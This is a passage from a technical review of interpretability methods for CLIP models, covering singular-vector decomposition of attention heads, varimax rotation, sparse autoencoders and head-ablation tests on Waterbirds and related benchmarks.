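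The phrases only partly reconstruct the vectors. Gentile and colleagues plot the similarity scores without listing them, but averaged over the last four layers, even 50 phrases seem to reach at most about 0.6, which corresponds to 36% of a vector's squared length. Some loss is unavoidable because the joint embedding space has 768 dimensions and the residual stream has 1,024. A random residual-stream direction mapped into the joint space and back would have a similarity of about 0.87 with the original. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some vectors also contain information that no phrase describes.

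They then replaced all the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions, and accuracy hardly fell on ImageNet or on pictures of cars, flowers and pets. As with the neurons' principal components, errors in different channels may cancel out, and the earlier layers were left unchanged. The test therefore supports the channel descriptions taken together more than any single one.

Both scores were lower in earlier layers. One likely reason is that the final projection was trained on the class token after the last layer, and a direction may mean something different before then. The phrases also suit late layers better, since they mostly name objects and scenes rather than edges or textures. *Traveling Words* (2023) applied the same decomposition to a language model and found interpretable patterns in most heads of layer 11, but in only one head of layer 5 and none in layer 0.

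### The channels of a colour head

One of the clearest examples is head 8 in layer 23 of ViT-L/14, a colour head that is not among the four identified from TextSpan's lists. The table shows its five strongest channels.

| Channel | Reads | Writes | Some phrases for the writing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellowish | Red | Pink red, red telephone, scarlet reds |
| 2 | Orange | Purple | Royal purple, purple pills, violet purple |
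| 3 | Yellow | Blue | Blue pink, Prussian blue, blue hair |
| 4 | Light green | Orange | Orange red colored, padparadscha sapphire |
| 5 | Brown | Yellow and blue | Nashville warbler, navy look, blue yellow |

This is more specific than one label for the whole head. If the labels are right, editing channel 3 could weaken only CLIP's response to blue. The weights also clarify head 11 in layer 23, whose TextSpan list looked incoherent. SITH describes each of the head's five strongest channels by letters, using odd phrases such as "fnma" and "dbcs" because they contain those letters. Gentile and colleagues also found heads for colours, locations and other themes in larger and smaller CLIP models.

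The labels for the reading directions are harder to accept. If they are right, channel 3 responds to yellow by moving the embedding towards blue. Other heads show the same pattern, with channels that read "women" and write "men", or read "house rooms" and write "outdoor locations". Gentile and colleagues rightly treat these pairs as closely related in meaning, but don't explain why a yellow object should make an image's embedding bluer. The head may counteract the colour it reads, perhaps to correct for other heads. More likely, the labels for the reading directions are unreliable, because they also depend on a projection made for the end of the network. Gentile and colleagues give this reason for the slightly lower fidelity they report for the left singular vectors. Showing CLIP plain yellow and blue squares and measuring what channel 3 writes could test which explanation is right.

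The signs of the singular vectors cause another problem. *Traveling Words* points out that each singular value allows two pairs of vectors, $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$, which describe the same channel. When a token points away from $u$, the head writes along $-v$. COMP allows no negative weights, so its description of $v$ covers only one end of the channel, and the choice of end is arbitrary. Running COMP on $-v$ as well would describe the other end, but it would not resolve the puzzle about yellow and blue, because reversing both vectors leaves the channel unchanged.

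### How free of data is it?

Gentile and colleagues call SITH fully data-free and argue that it therefore avoids biases from the choice of images. This is true of the singular vectors, because anyone with the same weights will get the same channels, apart from signs and ties between singular values.

The labels, however, depend on images as well as weights. Gentile and colleagues computed the mean image embedding from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images. This step needs only an average, so a smaller collection would probably work, but a very different one might change the labels.

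The phrases matter more, because a channel can't get a label that isn't in the list. They come from ConceptNet 5.5, a database of general knowledge with 1.35 million entries. Gentile and colleagues make the same point about other lists. TextSpan's pool of 3,498 descriptions and another pool of 15,000 common words and phrases both exclude unsafe content, so neither could identify a channel for nudity. The second pool also drops phrases that are very similar to others, so it loses distinctions such as "cherry red" versus "scarlet red".

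ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity of the four pools tested, but part of that advantage comes from pool size, because a larger pool contains closer matches by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 1.35 million random vectors would typically account for about 3% of a direction's squared length, and the closest of 3,498 for about 1.6%. Checking whether a channel keeps the same theme when the pool changes would be more informative than comparing fidelity.

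CLIP's text encoder also learned what phrases mean from captioned pictures. One channel of the location head (layer 21, head 11) has the labels "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego" and "catalina island". If captions often mention surfing and southern California together, the encoder will give the two similar embeddings, and we can't tell from the labels whether the channel represents a place, an activity or a kind of scenery.

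Images can help to check such labels. Gentile and colleagues ranked CC12M images by how closely their class tokens matched each singular vector, and GPT-5-mini rated how well the top four fitted the description on a scale from 0 to 2. SITH scored higher than TextSpan, even when TextSpan used ConceptNet. The instructions were lenient. They encouraged GPT-5-mini to be imaginative and allowed full marks if two of the four images shared a theme from the list. But GPT-5-mini rated both methods under the same instructions, so the comparison still favours SITH.

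### Suppressing unsafe content

If a channel's label is right, changing the channel's singular value should change how CLIP handles the labeled concept. Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each channel's phrases from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). They removed channels rated 4 or 5 by setting their singular values to 0, and reversed channels rated 3 by setting theirs to −1.

This rule is odd because it reverses the doubtful cases and only removes the clear ones. The value of −1 is also fixed regardless of the channel's original strength, so a channel with a singular value of 0.2 would become five times stronger in the opposite direction.

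They tested the edited model on ViSU, a set of safe images and captions with unsafe counterparts. The model searched a mix of safe and unsafe items, and the score is how often the query's safe item was among the top ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that other researchers trained to avoid unsafe content.

| Query | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP after the edit | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
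| Safe text | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe text | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

Gentile and colleagues emphasise the 1.5-point gain for unsafe images. This gain is very small compared with that of Safe-CLIP, whose lead on unsafe queries is far larger than its deficit on safe ones. The edit made CLIP only slightly safer, though it did little harm to normal searches. Text queries may have changed so little because the edit did not modify the text encoder. For images, unsafe content may also reach the embedding through earlier layers, MLPs or channels with harmless labels. The test had no control with randomly chosen channels, so even the 1.5-point gain is weak evidence that the labels were right.

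SITH did include a control with random factors when it strengthened the channels related to a classification task and weakened the others. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft, while the random factors lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The phrases therefore seem to contain some useful information. But the trained factors in *ResiDual* raised average accuracy by about 20 points on its ten datasets, so choosing what to strengthen by reading phrases works much less well than learning it from labelled pictures. SITH's largest gain came from removing background channels before classifying birds.

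### What fine-tuning changes

Gentile and colleagues also used SITH to study how CLIP adapts to a new task. They fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the last four layers on flowers, pets and birds, and compared each head's right singular vectors before and after. Their similarity measure was almost the same as the one Basile and colleagues used to compare a head's components across datasets.

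The vectors hardly changed during fine-tuning. The same was true with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank. Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights concepts CLIP already has instead of learning new ones.

The measurements show that the change was small, but not that it was a reweighting. Suppose a channel has a singular value of 1, and fine-tuning makes it also write 0.1 units along an entirely new direction. The old and new writing directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.995. A pure reweighting would change the singular values and leave the vectors exactly as they were. The difference between the two matrices,

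$$\Delta W=W_{VO}^{\text{after}}-W_{VO}^{\text{before}},$$

would then have the same singular vectors as the original, which one could check directly.

Gentile and colleagues instead described the singular vectors of $\Delta W$ with COMP. Most of the descriptions were related to the task. Training on flowers produced "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia", and training on pets produced "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau". These examples are striking, but the criterion for relatedness was generous. For flowers, GPT-5-mini counted a description as related if at least one of its five phrases concerned flowers or nature in general, including trees and outdoor scenes. If a fifth of all phrases met that standard and each were picked independently, 67% of the descriptions would pass by chance. COMP's phrases resemble each other, which would lower this figure. Running the same test on the original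 singular vectors would have given a proper baseline.

*CLIP-SVD* (Koleilat et al., 2026) provides better evidence that reweighting CLIP's existing directions can be enough. It adapts CLIP by adjusting the singular values of its weight matrices, using only 0.04% of the model's parameters. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods when labelled examples are few, on 11 datasets of natural images and 10 of biomedical ones. CLIP's existing directions therefore seem to cover much of what these tasks need, even if ordinary fine-tuning also adds new ones.

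## Do rotated components or sparse features separate concepts better?

Principal components and singular vectors must be orthogonal, but the directions for two concepts often aren't, so a component may mix concepts even when nothing else varies in the images. Researchers have tried two remedies on CLIP. One is to keep the leading components and rotate them together until each image scores high on only a few. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder, whose directions don't have to be orthogonal and can outnumber the dimensions of the space.

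### Why components mix concepts

Suppose two concepts occur independently, each with variance 1, and lie along $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$. The covariance matrix is

$$C=aa^{\top}+bb^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors point along the sum of the concepts, $a+b=(1.6,0.8)$, and their difference, $a-b=(0.4,-0.8)$. The first component accounts for 80% of the variance and is equally close to both concepts, so a high score on it doesn't show which of them an image contains. The concepts mix only because their directions overlap, since there is no nuisance variance here, unlike in the earlier brightness example.

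Orthogonal axes have a cosine similarity of 0, so no pair of them can match both concepts, $a$ and $b$, whose cosine similarity is 0.6. But rotating the two components by 45 degrees brings them closer to the concepts.

| Axis | Cosine with first concept | Cosine with second concept |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second principal component | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| First rotated axis | 0.95 | 0.32 |
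| Second rotated axis | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Each concept now has its own axis, but an image with only the first concept still scores a third as high on the second concept's axis as on the first's. If the concepts were orthogonal and equally strong, the eigenvalues would be equal, so variance could not determine the axes. The right rotation would then recover both concepts exactly.

Finding that rotation takes information other than variance. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* uses the fact that most concepts are absent from most images.

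### A test for structure that rotation would destroy

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* proposes a test for whether CLIP's image embeddings gather along certain directions, as they should if they contain concepts. A cloud of points without preferred directions would look the same however it was rotated.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the embeddings, $A\approx UDV^{\top}$, and keep the leading $k$ components. Each row of $U$ contains one image's scores, scaled so that no component counts for more just because it has more variance. Without this scaling, any elongated cloud would seem to have structure.
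2. Drop the first component, which mostly reflects the mean.
3. Calculate a statistic that is large when the scores favour certain directions. One option is the average excess kurtosis, ignoring its sign. This is 0 for a normal distribution and high when most scores are near zero and a few are very large. The other is the highest value that the varimax criterion, explained below, reaches under any rotation.
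4. Rotate each image's row at random, independently of the others, without changing its length. Recalculate the statistic, repeat this many times, and see how often the rotated data score as high as the real data.

For ImageNet's validation images, both statistics were far outside the range of the rotated versions. Pictures of random pixels gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.81, and random vectors gave 0.55 and 0.60, so the test does not find structure in noise. (The main text gives the CLIP model as ViT-L/14 and the appendix as ViT-B/32.)

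A positive result shows only that the embeddings favour some directions over others. Many copies of one photograph or a common watermark could also produce it, and the researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't deal with structured noise. A positive result is a good reason to look for a rotation, but it can't show that the resulting axes are concepts.

### Varimax rotation

Varimax is a method from factor analysis that Henry Kaiser published in 1958. If $S=UDR$ contains the scores after a rotation $R$, varimax chooses the $R$ that maximises

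$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{i\ell}^{4}-\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{i\ell}^{2}\Big)^{2}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared scores on one axis. If two images both score 1 on an axis, their squared scores have a variance of 0. If one image scores 1.41 and the other 0, the squared scores are 2 and 0, which have the same total but a variance of 1. Varimax therefore tends to produce axes on which a few images score high and the rest score close to zero. In the example with two concepts, if each concept appears in 5% of images and the data is centred, varimax picks exactly the rotated axes in the table.

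The rotated scores are $Z=UDR$ and the rotated directions are the columns of $Y=VR$. Since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix,

$$ZY^{\top}=UDRR^{\top}V^{\top}=UDV^{\top}.$$

Rotation therefore neither loses nor adds information. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* reports that its method reconstructs embeddings much better than SpLiCE, which represents each embedding as a weighted sum of a few words. That advantage comes from the singular value decomposition, and any other rotation would have it too.

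The researchers prove that varimax finds the true concept directions, apart from their order and signs, if those directions are orthogonal and three other conditions hold. The images must be independent draws from one distribution, the concepts must vary independently of each other, and each concept's scores must have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Photographs probably meet the kurtosis condition, but their concepts don't all vary independently, since boats usually appear with water, and concept directions often aren't orthogonal. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that varimax finds the true directions in CLIP, though it may still come close.

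The researchers directly compared raw and rotated components for two of 50 concepts from ViT-B/32 embeddings of ImageNet. They picked the first concept by hand to show the method at its best, and the second at random. For the first, all four texts closest to the rotated direction describe butterflies feeding, while the texts for the raw component include a monarch butterfly, a rain barrel, a room divider and the Gulf of Mexico. For the second, the rotated component's images show screws, and its texts are about drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and screwdrivers. The raw component's images are a mix of screws and knitwear.

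The random example is more informative, and it also favours rotation. But one random and one selected example are too few to show how often rotation helps. To measure this, people could rate all 50 components of each kind without knowing which were rotated.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder drops the requirement that directions be orthogonal. Its encoder turns an embedding or activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

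$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

where the second term is the sparsity penalty. The columns have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns huge.

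In the example with two concepts, the decoder can use $a$ and $b$ themselves. The encoder can read the first concept with $(1,-0.75)$ and the second with $(0,1.25)$, because each vector has a dot product of 1 with its own concept and 0 with the other. The autoencoder can therefore separate overlapping concepts completely.

A sparse autoencoder can also represent more features than the space has dimensions, as it must if CLIP stores concepts in superposition. Take three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. An image with only the first feature, at strength 2, has the vector $(2,0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU changes the negative values to 0, leaving the correct feature strengths of 2, 0 and 0. Principal component analysis could provide only two directions in this plane.

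This works as long as few features are active at once. If the first two both had strength 2, the same encoder would return 1, 1 and 0, half the true strengths.

The penalty grows with total activation, which helps select the right directions. For an image with only the first concept, at strength 1, the total activation is 1 if the features are $a$ and $b$, 1.26 with the rotated axes and 1.34 with the principal components. But when both concepts are present at strength 1, the total is 2 with $a$ and $b$ and only 1.79 with a single feature along $a+b$. If the two concepts often occur together, the autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for the combination, so sparse features can mix concepts too, though for a different reason than components do.

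The penalty also makes every activation slightly too small, because smaller activations are penalized less. TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the others to zero. But they use the same number of features for a plain blue sky as for a crowded market.

The first sparse autoencoders for CLIP's image encoder appeared in 2024. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe PatchSAE, which has 49,152 features for the 768-dimensional residual stream of a ViT-B/16. They trained it on every token from the second-to-last layer, so each feature has an activation for every patch. One feature responds to the written word "MILK", and another activates on the hen in two pictures with very different styles. Many of the rarely active features had no clear meaning.

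### Reconstruction is not separation

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to avoid both the shrinking and the fixed number of features. During training, their autoencoder rebuilds each embedding several times, first from its 64 most active features, then from 128, and so on up to all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\|x-\hat{x}_i\|^2.$$

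With equal weights $\alpha_i$, all levels count the same. With reverse weights, errors from short lists count more, which encourages the autoencoder to put the most important information into a few features. After training, it can use as many features as each image requires.

They compared autoencoders with 6,144 features each, trained on the 768-dimensional final embeddings from ViT-L/14. The last column shows the number of features that passed their test for a clear name.

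| Autoencoder | Activations at zero | Variance unexplained | Features never active in training data | Validated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 0 | 29 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.001 | 55.3% | 0.2% | 0 | 8 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 335 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 296 | 134 |
| Hierarchical, reverse weights | 82.9% | 0.7% | 4 | 140 |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 22 | 125 |

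The hierarchical versions reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly, but their codes are hardly sparse. Although 82.9% of activations are zero, an average image still activates about 1,050 features, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding itself. Good reconstruction is therefore unsurprising, and using all 768 principal components would reconstruct the embedding exactly.

TopK keeps 64 of 6,144 activations, which should leave about 99% at zero, but the reported figure is 95%. Perhaps the limit did not apply during the evaluation, which would make the comparison of sparsity less reliable.

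Zaigrajew and colleagues named features by comparing each one's decoder column with CLIP's embeddings of common caption words. They accepted a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, and they allowed each feature only one concept. The feature they named "smile" is most active for images of smiling people and captions about them.

By this rule, only 2.3% of the features in the best hierarchical autoencoder represent a validated concept. The true share is probably higher, because the word list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a feature that responded only to blue could match all three about equally and fail the test. TopK with $k=64$ found the most concepts despite having the worst reconstruction in the table, so reconstruction quality doesn't reliably indicate how well an autoencoder separates concepts.

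### Principal components against a sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used both principal components and sparse features for the same task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ImageNet but can make it worse on unusual versions of the same classes, such as sketches. Limiting how much the embeddings change helps prevent this, and the researchers compared several ways of limiting the change.

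For the sparse version, they trained a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 features, 16 of them active per image, on the original model's embeddings. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's embedding during fine-tuning and $\Delta s$ the change in its feature activations. They penalised

$$\|\Delta r-W_{\text{dec}}\Delta s\|^2,$$

the part of the change that the features can't express. They also penalised features that had been inactive for that image before fine-tuning.

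The baseline used the first 16 principal components of the original embeddings. It again penalised any change outside these directions, as well as the size of the changes along them. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/16, with the last column averaged over four variants of ImageNet.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet | Average of variants |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
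| Penalty on the squared length of $\Delta r$ | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Principal components | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The sparse autoencoder beats the principal components by 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on the variants. Its results varied by about 0.1 between training runs. The simple length penalty, which uses no special directions, does equally well, so the benefit seems to come from limiting the change rather than from the choice of directions. Morelli and colleagues themselves call the performance gain over such penalties marginal.

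The autoencoder's design mattered more. With 1,024 or 4,096 features instead of 2,048, the average on the variants fell to about 62%, and with 32 active features instead of 16, it fell to 60.7%. The researchers didn't retune the penalties for these versions, so retuning might reduce the gap.

The autoencoder also had more freedom in this comparison, because it can choose a different 16 of its 2,048 directions for each image, while the principal components are the same 16 for every image. That makes the components' strong performance surprising. A harder task might have separated the methods. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the autoencoder reached an F1 score of 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6), against 34.7 for the length penalty, but the researchers report no result for principal components on this task.

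Accuracy can't show which method separates concepts better, because two sets of directions that span the same space allow the same changes, even if one set has a direction for each concept and the other mixes them all. The sparse features do make it easier to read what fine-tuning changed. For example, CLIP had mistaken one picture of a pirate ship for a schooner, and after fine-tuning the "pirate ship" feature became stronger than the "schooner" feature.

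A direct test could use pictures in which shape, colour and background vary independently. It would measure how closely each principal component, rotated component and sparse feature follows its best-matching concept, and how much it responds to other concepts. A fair test would have to account for the number of directions, since the best of 2,048 features will match a concept more closely by chance than the best of 16 components.

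### Features shared by images and text

Ideally, a concept such as "dog" would have one feature that responds to both pictures of dogs and the word. Autoencoders trained on both CLIP's image and text embeddings often learn separate features for images and text instead. The separation between image and text embeddings, known as the modality gap, also dominates the leading principal components of the combined data.

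In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) add a small training-loss term that rewards similar feature activations for an image and its caption. They assume that a concept truly shared by images and captions has the same energy (average squared activation) in both.

Rewarding shared features could create them where none exist, so the researchers first tested the method on synthetic data with known features. When the shared features had the same direction for images and texts, the aligned autoencoder matched the true pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.52, which is far from full recovery but better than an ordinary autoencoder's 0.29. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the extra term did not reduce accuracy.

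In ViT-B/32, the reward lowered the explained variance only from 85.9% to 83.7%. The contribution of shared features to the match between images and captions rose from 0.33 to 4.23 times that of features specific to one kind of data. Dhimoïla and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase across models, but their table shows this only for ViT-B/32. In the other five models, the ratio grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

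Removing the features specific to images or texts nearly closed the modality gap, and in most models it hardly affected how well CLIP matched images with captions. In ViT-B/32, however, recall fell by 0.125 even with the aligned autoencoder, so some of the features classed as specific to one modality must still help with matching there.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, build sparsity into CLIP's training instead. They expand the final embedding of a ViT-L/14 from 768 to 55,296 dimensions and apply a ReLU, then train on image-caption pairs in the usual way, without a decoder. In small-scale tests, more dimensions improved accuracy only with the ReLU. This is expected because the outputs of a linear map from 768 numbers span at most 768 dimensions, however long each output is.

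Because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, it also creates a training incentive, absent in ordinary CLIP, to align concepts with the axes of the joint embedding space.

The table compares an ordinary CLIP model with two sparse ones, in which an average of 0.66% and 0.47% of the coordinates are active.

| Test | Ordinary | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
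| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Right image ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption ranked first for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance. This holds for classification, but their sparse models were clearly worse at matching images with captions. The researchers suspect that the models focus on an image's main subject, while captions often mention several subjects. The sparse image encoder also has 14% more parameters, so sparsity alone may not explain its classification results.

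Most features respond to both images and words. For example, the "British" feature responds to images of British money, buildings and food, and to words that are mostly the names of cities. The researchers also used the original CLIP's embeddings to measure how similar the images that activate each feature are. The average similarity on ImageNet was 0.559 for the sparser model, about 0.52 for two existing autoencoders and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. However, features that respond to fewer images tend to score higher, even if a broader feature such as "red" is just as clear.

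These features show that CLIP can learn a code in which most features are shared. But they belong to a new model, so they don't show where an existing CLIP model represents "British".

### Objections to sparse features

One objection to sparse features is the computation they require. Morelli and colleagues needed 56 minutes to compute and store the ImageNet embeddings and 14 minutes to train the autoencoder, on a single graphics processor. That is much less than fine-tuning, which took nearly two hours for each of ten rounds, and other projects can reuse the result. But an autoencoder for all tokens, such as PatchSAE, processes 197 vectors per image instead of one, and Sparse CLIP requires retraining the whole model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs.

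Principal components still take much less computation. For embeddings with 512 dimensions, one only needs the eigenvectors of a 512 × 512 covariance matrix, which a computer can find in well under a minute. Morelli and colleagues nevertheless used an approximate method because they considered a full decomposition of the ImageNet embeddings too computationally demanding.

Sparse features are also less reproducible. Dhimoïla and colleagues cite earlier work by Fel and others in which the learned features varied substantially with the random starting point. Principal components don't have this problem, except when eigenvalues are almost equal. But a reproducible component can still mix concepts, as the first component does in the two-concept example. For sparse features, the reward for shared features may narrow the choice between solutions. Another option is to train several autoencoders and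 keep only the features that recur.

The sparsity penalty can also split a concept. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for "dog" and another for "poodle", and the "poodle" direction already includes most of what "dog" stands for. Using only "poodle" for a picture of a poodle then gives a lower penalty than using both, so the "dog" feature may respond to every dog except poodles. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention this effect, called feature absorption, as one possible reason why their features aren't fully orthogonal.

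Their hierarchical training should reduce splitting, because the 64 most active features have to describe the image fairly well on their own. But the ranking changes from image to image, so no feature is permanently assigned to a broad concept. The number of validated concepts also fell as the dictionary grew, from 140 with 6,144 features to 132 with 12,288 and 121 with 24,576.

The names are uncertain as well. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the word embeddings, as an earlier method does, the highest similarities between features and words were only about 0.15 to 0.2. Without this step, they exceeded 0.42. The best-matching feature stayed the same for over 95% of the words, so the choice hardly affects which feature gets a name. But it does affect how many features pass a fixed threshold, so the count of 140 depends partly on this convention. A general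 word such as "mammal" may also match both a "cat" and a "dog" feature.

Principal components are no easier to name, as the mixed texts for the raw butterfly component show. Sparse CLIP's features are easier to name because they respond to words directly. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. Some features still had two themes, such as one for both dog roses and rose hips. Names can also become outdated if training continues, as with one feature that responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

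## How is a claimed location tested?

A claim that a head "represents water backgrounds" can mean three things, and each needs its own test. The head's output may correlate with water in the picture, it may affect CLIP's answers, or it may encode water backgrounds and nothing else.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the concept | Measure its output on new pictures in which the concept varies independently of everything else | Other concepts and other components |
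| It drives the output | Remove it and see whether answers about the concept change | The same number of random components from the same layers |
| It carries that concept alone | Remove it and measure answers about other concepts as well | Components with other labels |

Suppose removing a "water" head lowers accuracy on backgrounds by 20 points. If removing a random head from the same layer lowers it by 18 points, there is little reason to single out the water head. If removing the random head lowers it by only 1 point, the model's answers do depend on the water head in particular. But if removing the water head also lowers accuracy on the colours of birds by 20 points, "water" describes only part of what the head does.

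"Alone" can also mean that no other component carries the concept. To test that, researchers can remove the head and train a probe on what remains. If the probe still detects water, other components carry the information too.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Many of these tests use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. Its images show landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which makes four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. These invented classifiers show why worst-group accuracy matters, assuming equal-sized groups.

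| Classifier | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bird and background | 95% | 70% | 90% | 45% | 75% | 45% |
| Uses background only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin has the best worst-group accuracy although it ignores the picture, so one should always read this number next to the average.

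Gandelsman and colleagues chose heads to remove by reading their TextSpan descriptions. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replace the reading with a comparison:

1. Take the mismatched pictures, such as waterbirds on land, and separate those CLIP gets wrong from those it gets right.
2. For each picture, find the head that adds most to the predicted class's lead over the other class.
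3. Compare how often each head comes top in the two sets.

When CLIP misclassifies a bird shown against a mismatched background, the background has probably outweighed the bird. A head that ranks first in 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones is therefore a likely background head, while one that ranks first in 20% of the wrong answers and 65% of the right ones is a likely bird head. Yeo and colleagues mean-ablate the background heads and strengthen the bird heads by adding a second copy of their output along text directions for the birds' features, which GPT-4o supplies.

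The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, for three OpenCLIP models.

| Method | Change to the model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 49.7%, 72.1% | 44.5%, 72.3% | 50.3%, 69.5% |
| TextSpan | Remove heads chosen by hand | 62.3%, 76.7% | 61.8%, 78.5% | 58.7%, 71.5% |
| Yeo and colleagues, true background labels | Remove background heads, strengthen bird heads | 73.3%, 74.6% | 74.6%, 84.1% | 71.3%, 74.9% |
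| Yeo and colleagues, backgrounds labelled by CLIP | The same | 61.8%, 72.0% | 75.5%, 84.0% | 73.7%, 77.4% |

Each column uses the same model and test pictures throughout. The first two rows show that removing TextSpan-labelled heads raises the average as well as the worst group, so this is a real improvement. The lower rows can't show whether Yeo and colleagues found better heads to remove, because the methods in those rows also strengthen other heads. Removing heads alone improved on the original model, but less than strengthening heads alone. Applying both treatments to random heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads matters.

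Removing SITH's background channels and removing rotated background components have also improved bird classification, but in separate experiments, so the gains shouldn't be ranked together. The edits also differ in size. Ablating a head in ViT-L/14 removes up to 64 directions of variation, while removing a SITH channel removes one. Removing a rotated component from the final embedding also removes one direction, but from the output of every head and MLP.

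For a fairer comparison with TextSpan, one can look at a test in which Yeo and colleagues only ablated heads. They searched FairFace, a collection of portraits, for descriptions such as "evil person" and measured the gender balance of the top 1,000 results with

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\log\frac{r_g}{1/|G|},$$

where $r_g$ is the share of gender $g$ and $|G|$ is the number of genders. The published values are 100 times this. ViT-B/16 went from 31.3 to 16.8, roughly from a 68:32 split to 59:41. The TextSpan heads gave exactly the same result, and the two methods also tied on ViT-L/14, at 26.2. They probably selected the same heads or nearly the same ones. If so, the advantage of the automatic method is that nobody has to interpret the lists.

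Removing the background heads from Waterbirds helped much less on CounterAnimal, which has photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes against helpful and unhelpful backgrounds. Accuracy on the harder photographs rose only from 66.1% to 66.3% in ViT-L/14 and from 72.7% to 73.8% in ViT-H/14. Removing the TextSpan heads lowered accuracy to 62.5% and 71.4%, respectively. Those heads may carry information that helps to recognise animals, or the backgrounds in CounterAnimal may depend on other heads.

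Yeo and colleagues also found that removing their background heads barely affected CLIP's ability to recognise the background itself. Removing a different set of heads, chosen for that task, impaired it far more. They conclude that the original heads encode the association between background and bird rather than the background alone. The selection method alone may explain this result. It selects heads that push the embedding towards the name of a bird, so it would miss a head that encodes "ocean" in a direction unrelated to either class. For gender, they found that the same heads encoded both the association and gender itself.

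### Attribution patching

Yeo and colleagues score an attention head by taking the dot product of its output with the embeddings of the class names. This method, known as the logit lens, captures only the head's direct effect, which can be misleading.

Suppose "butterfly" lies along (1, 0) and an early component writes (0, 1). The logit lens gives the component a score of 0, but if a later head turns (0, 1) into (3, 0), the component adds 3 to the butterfly score. The logit lens can also overstate a component's effect. If a component writes (3, 0) and a later layer cancels this by writing (−3, 0), the lens gives a score of 3 but the net effect is 0. Both errors are more likely for components in early layers, because more of the network comes after them.

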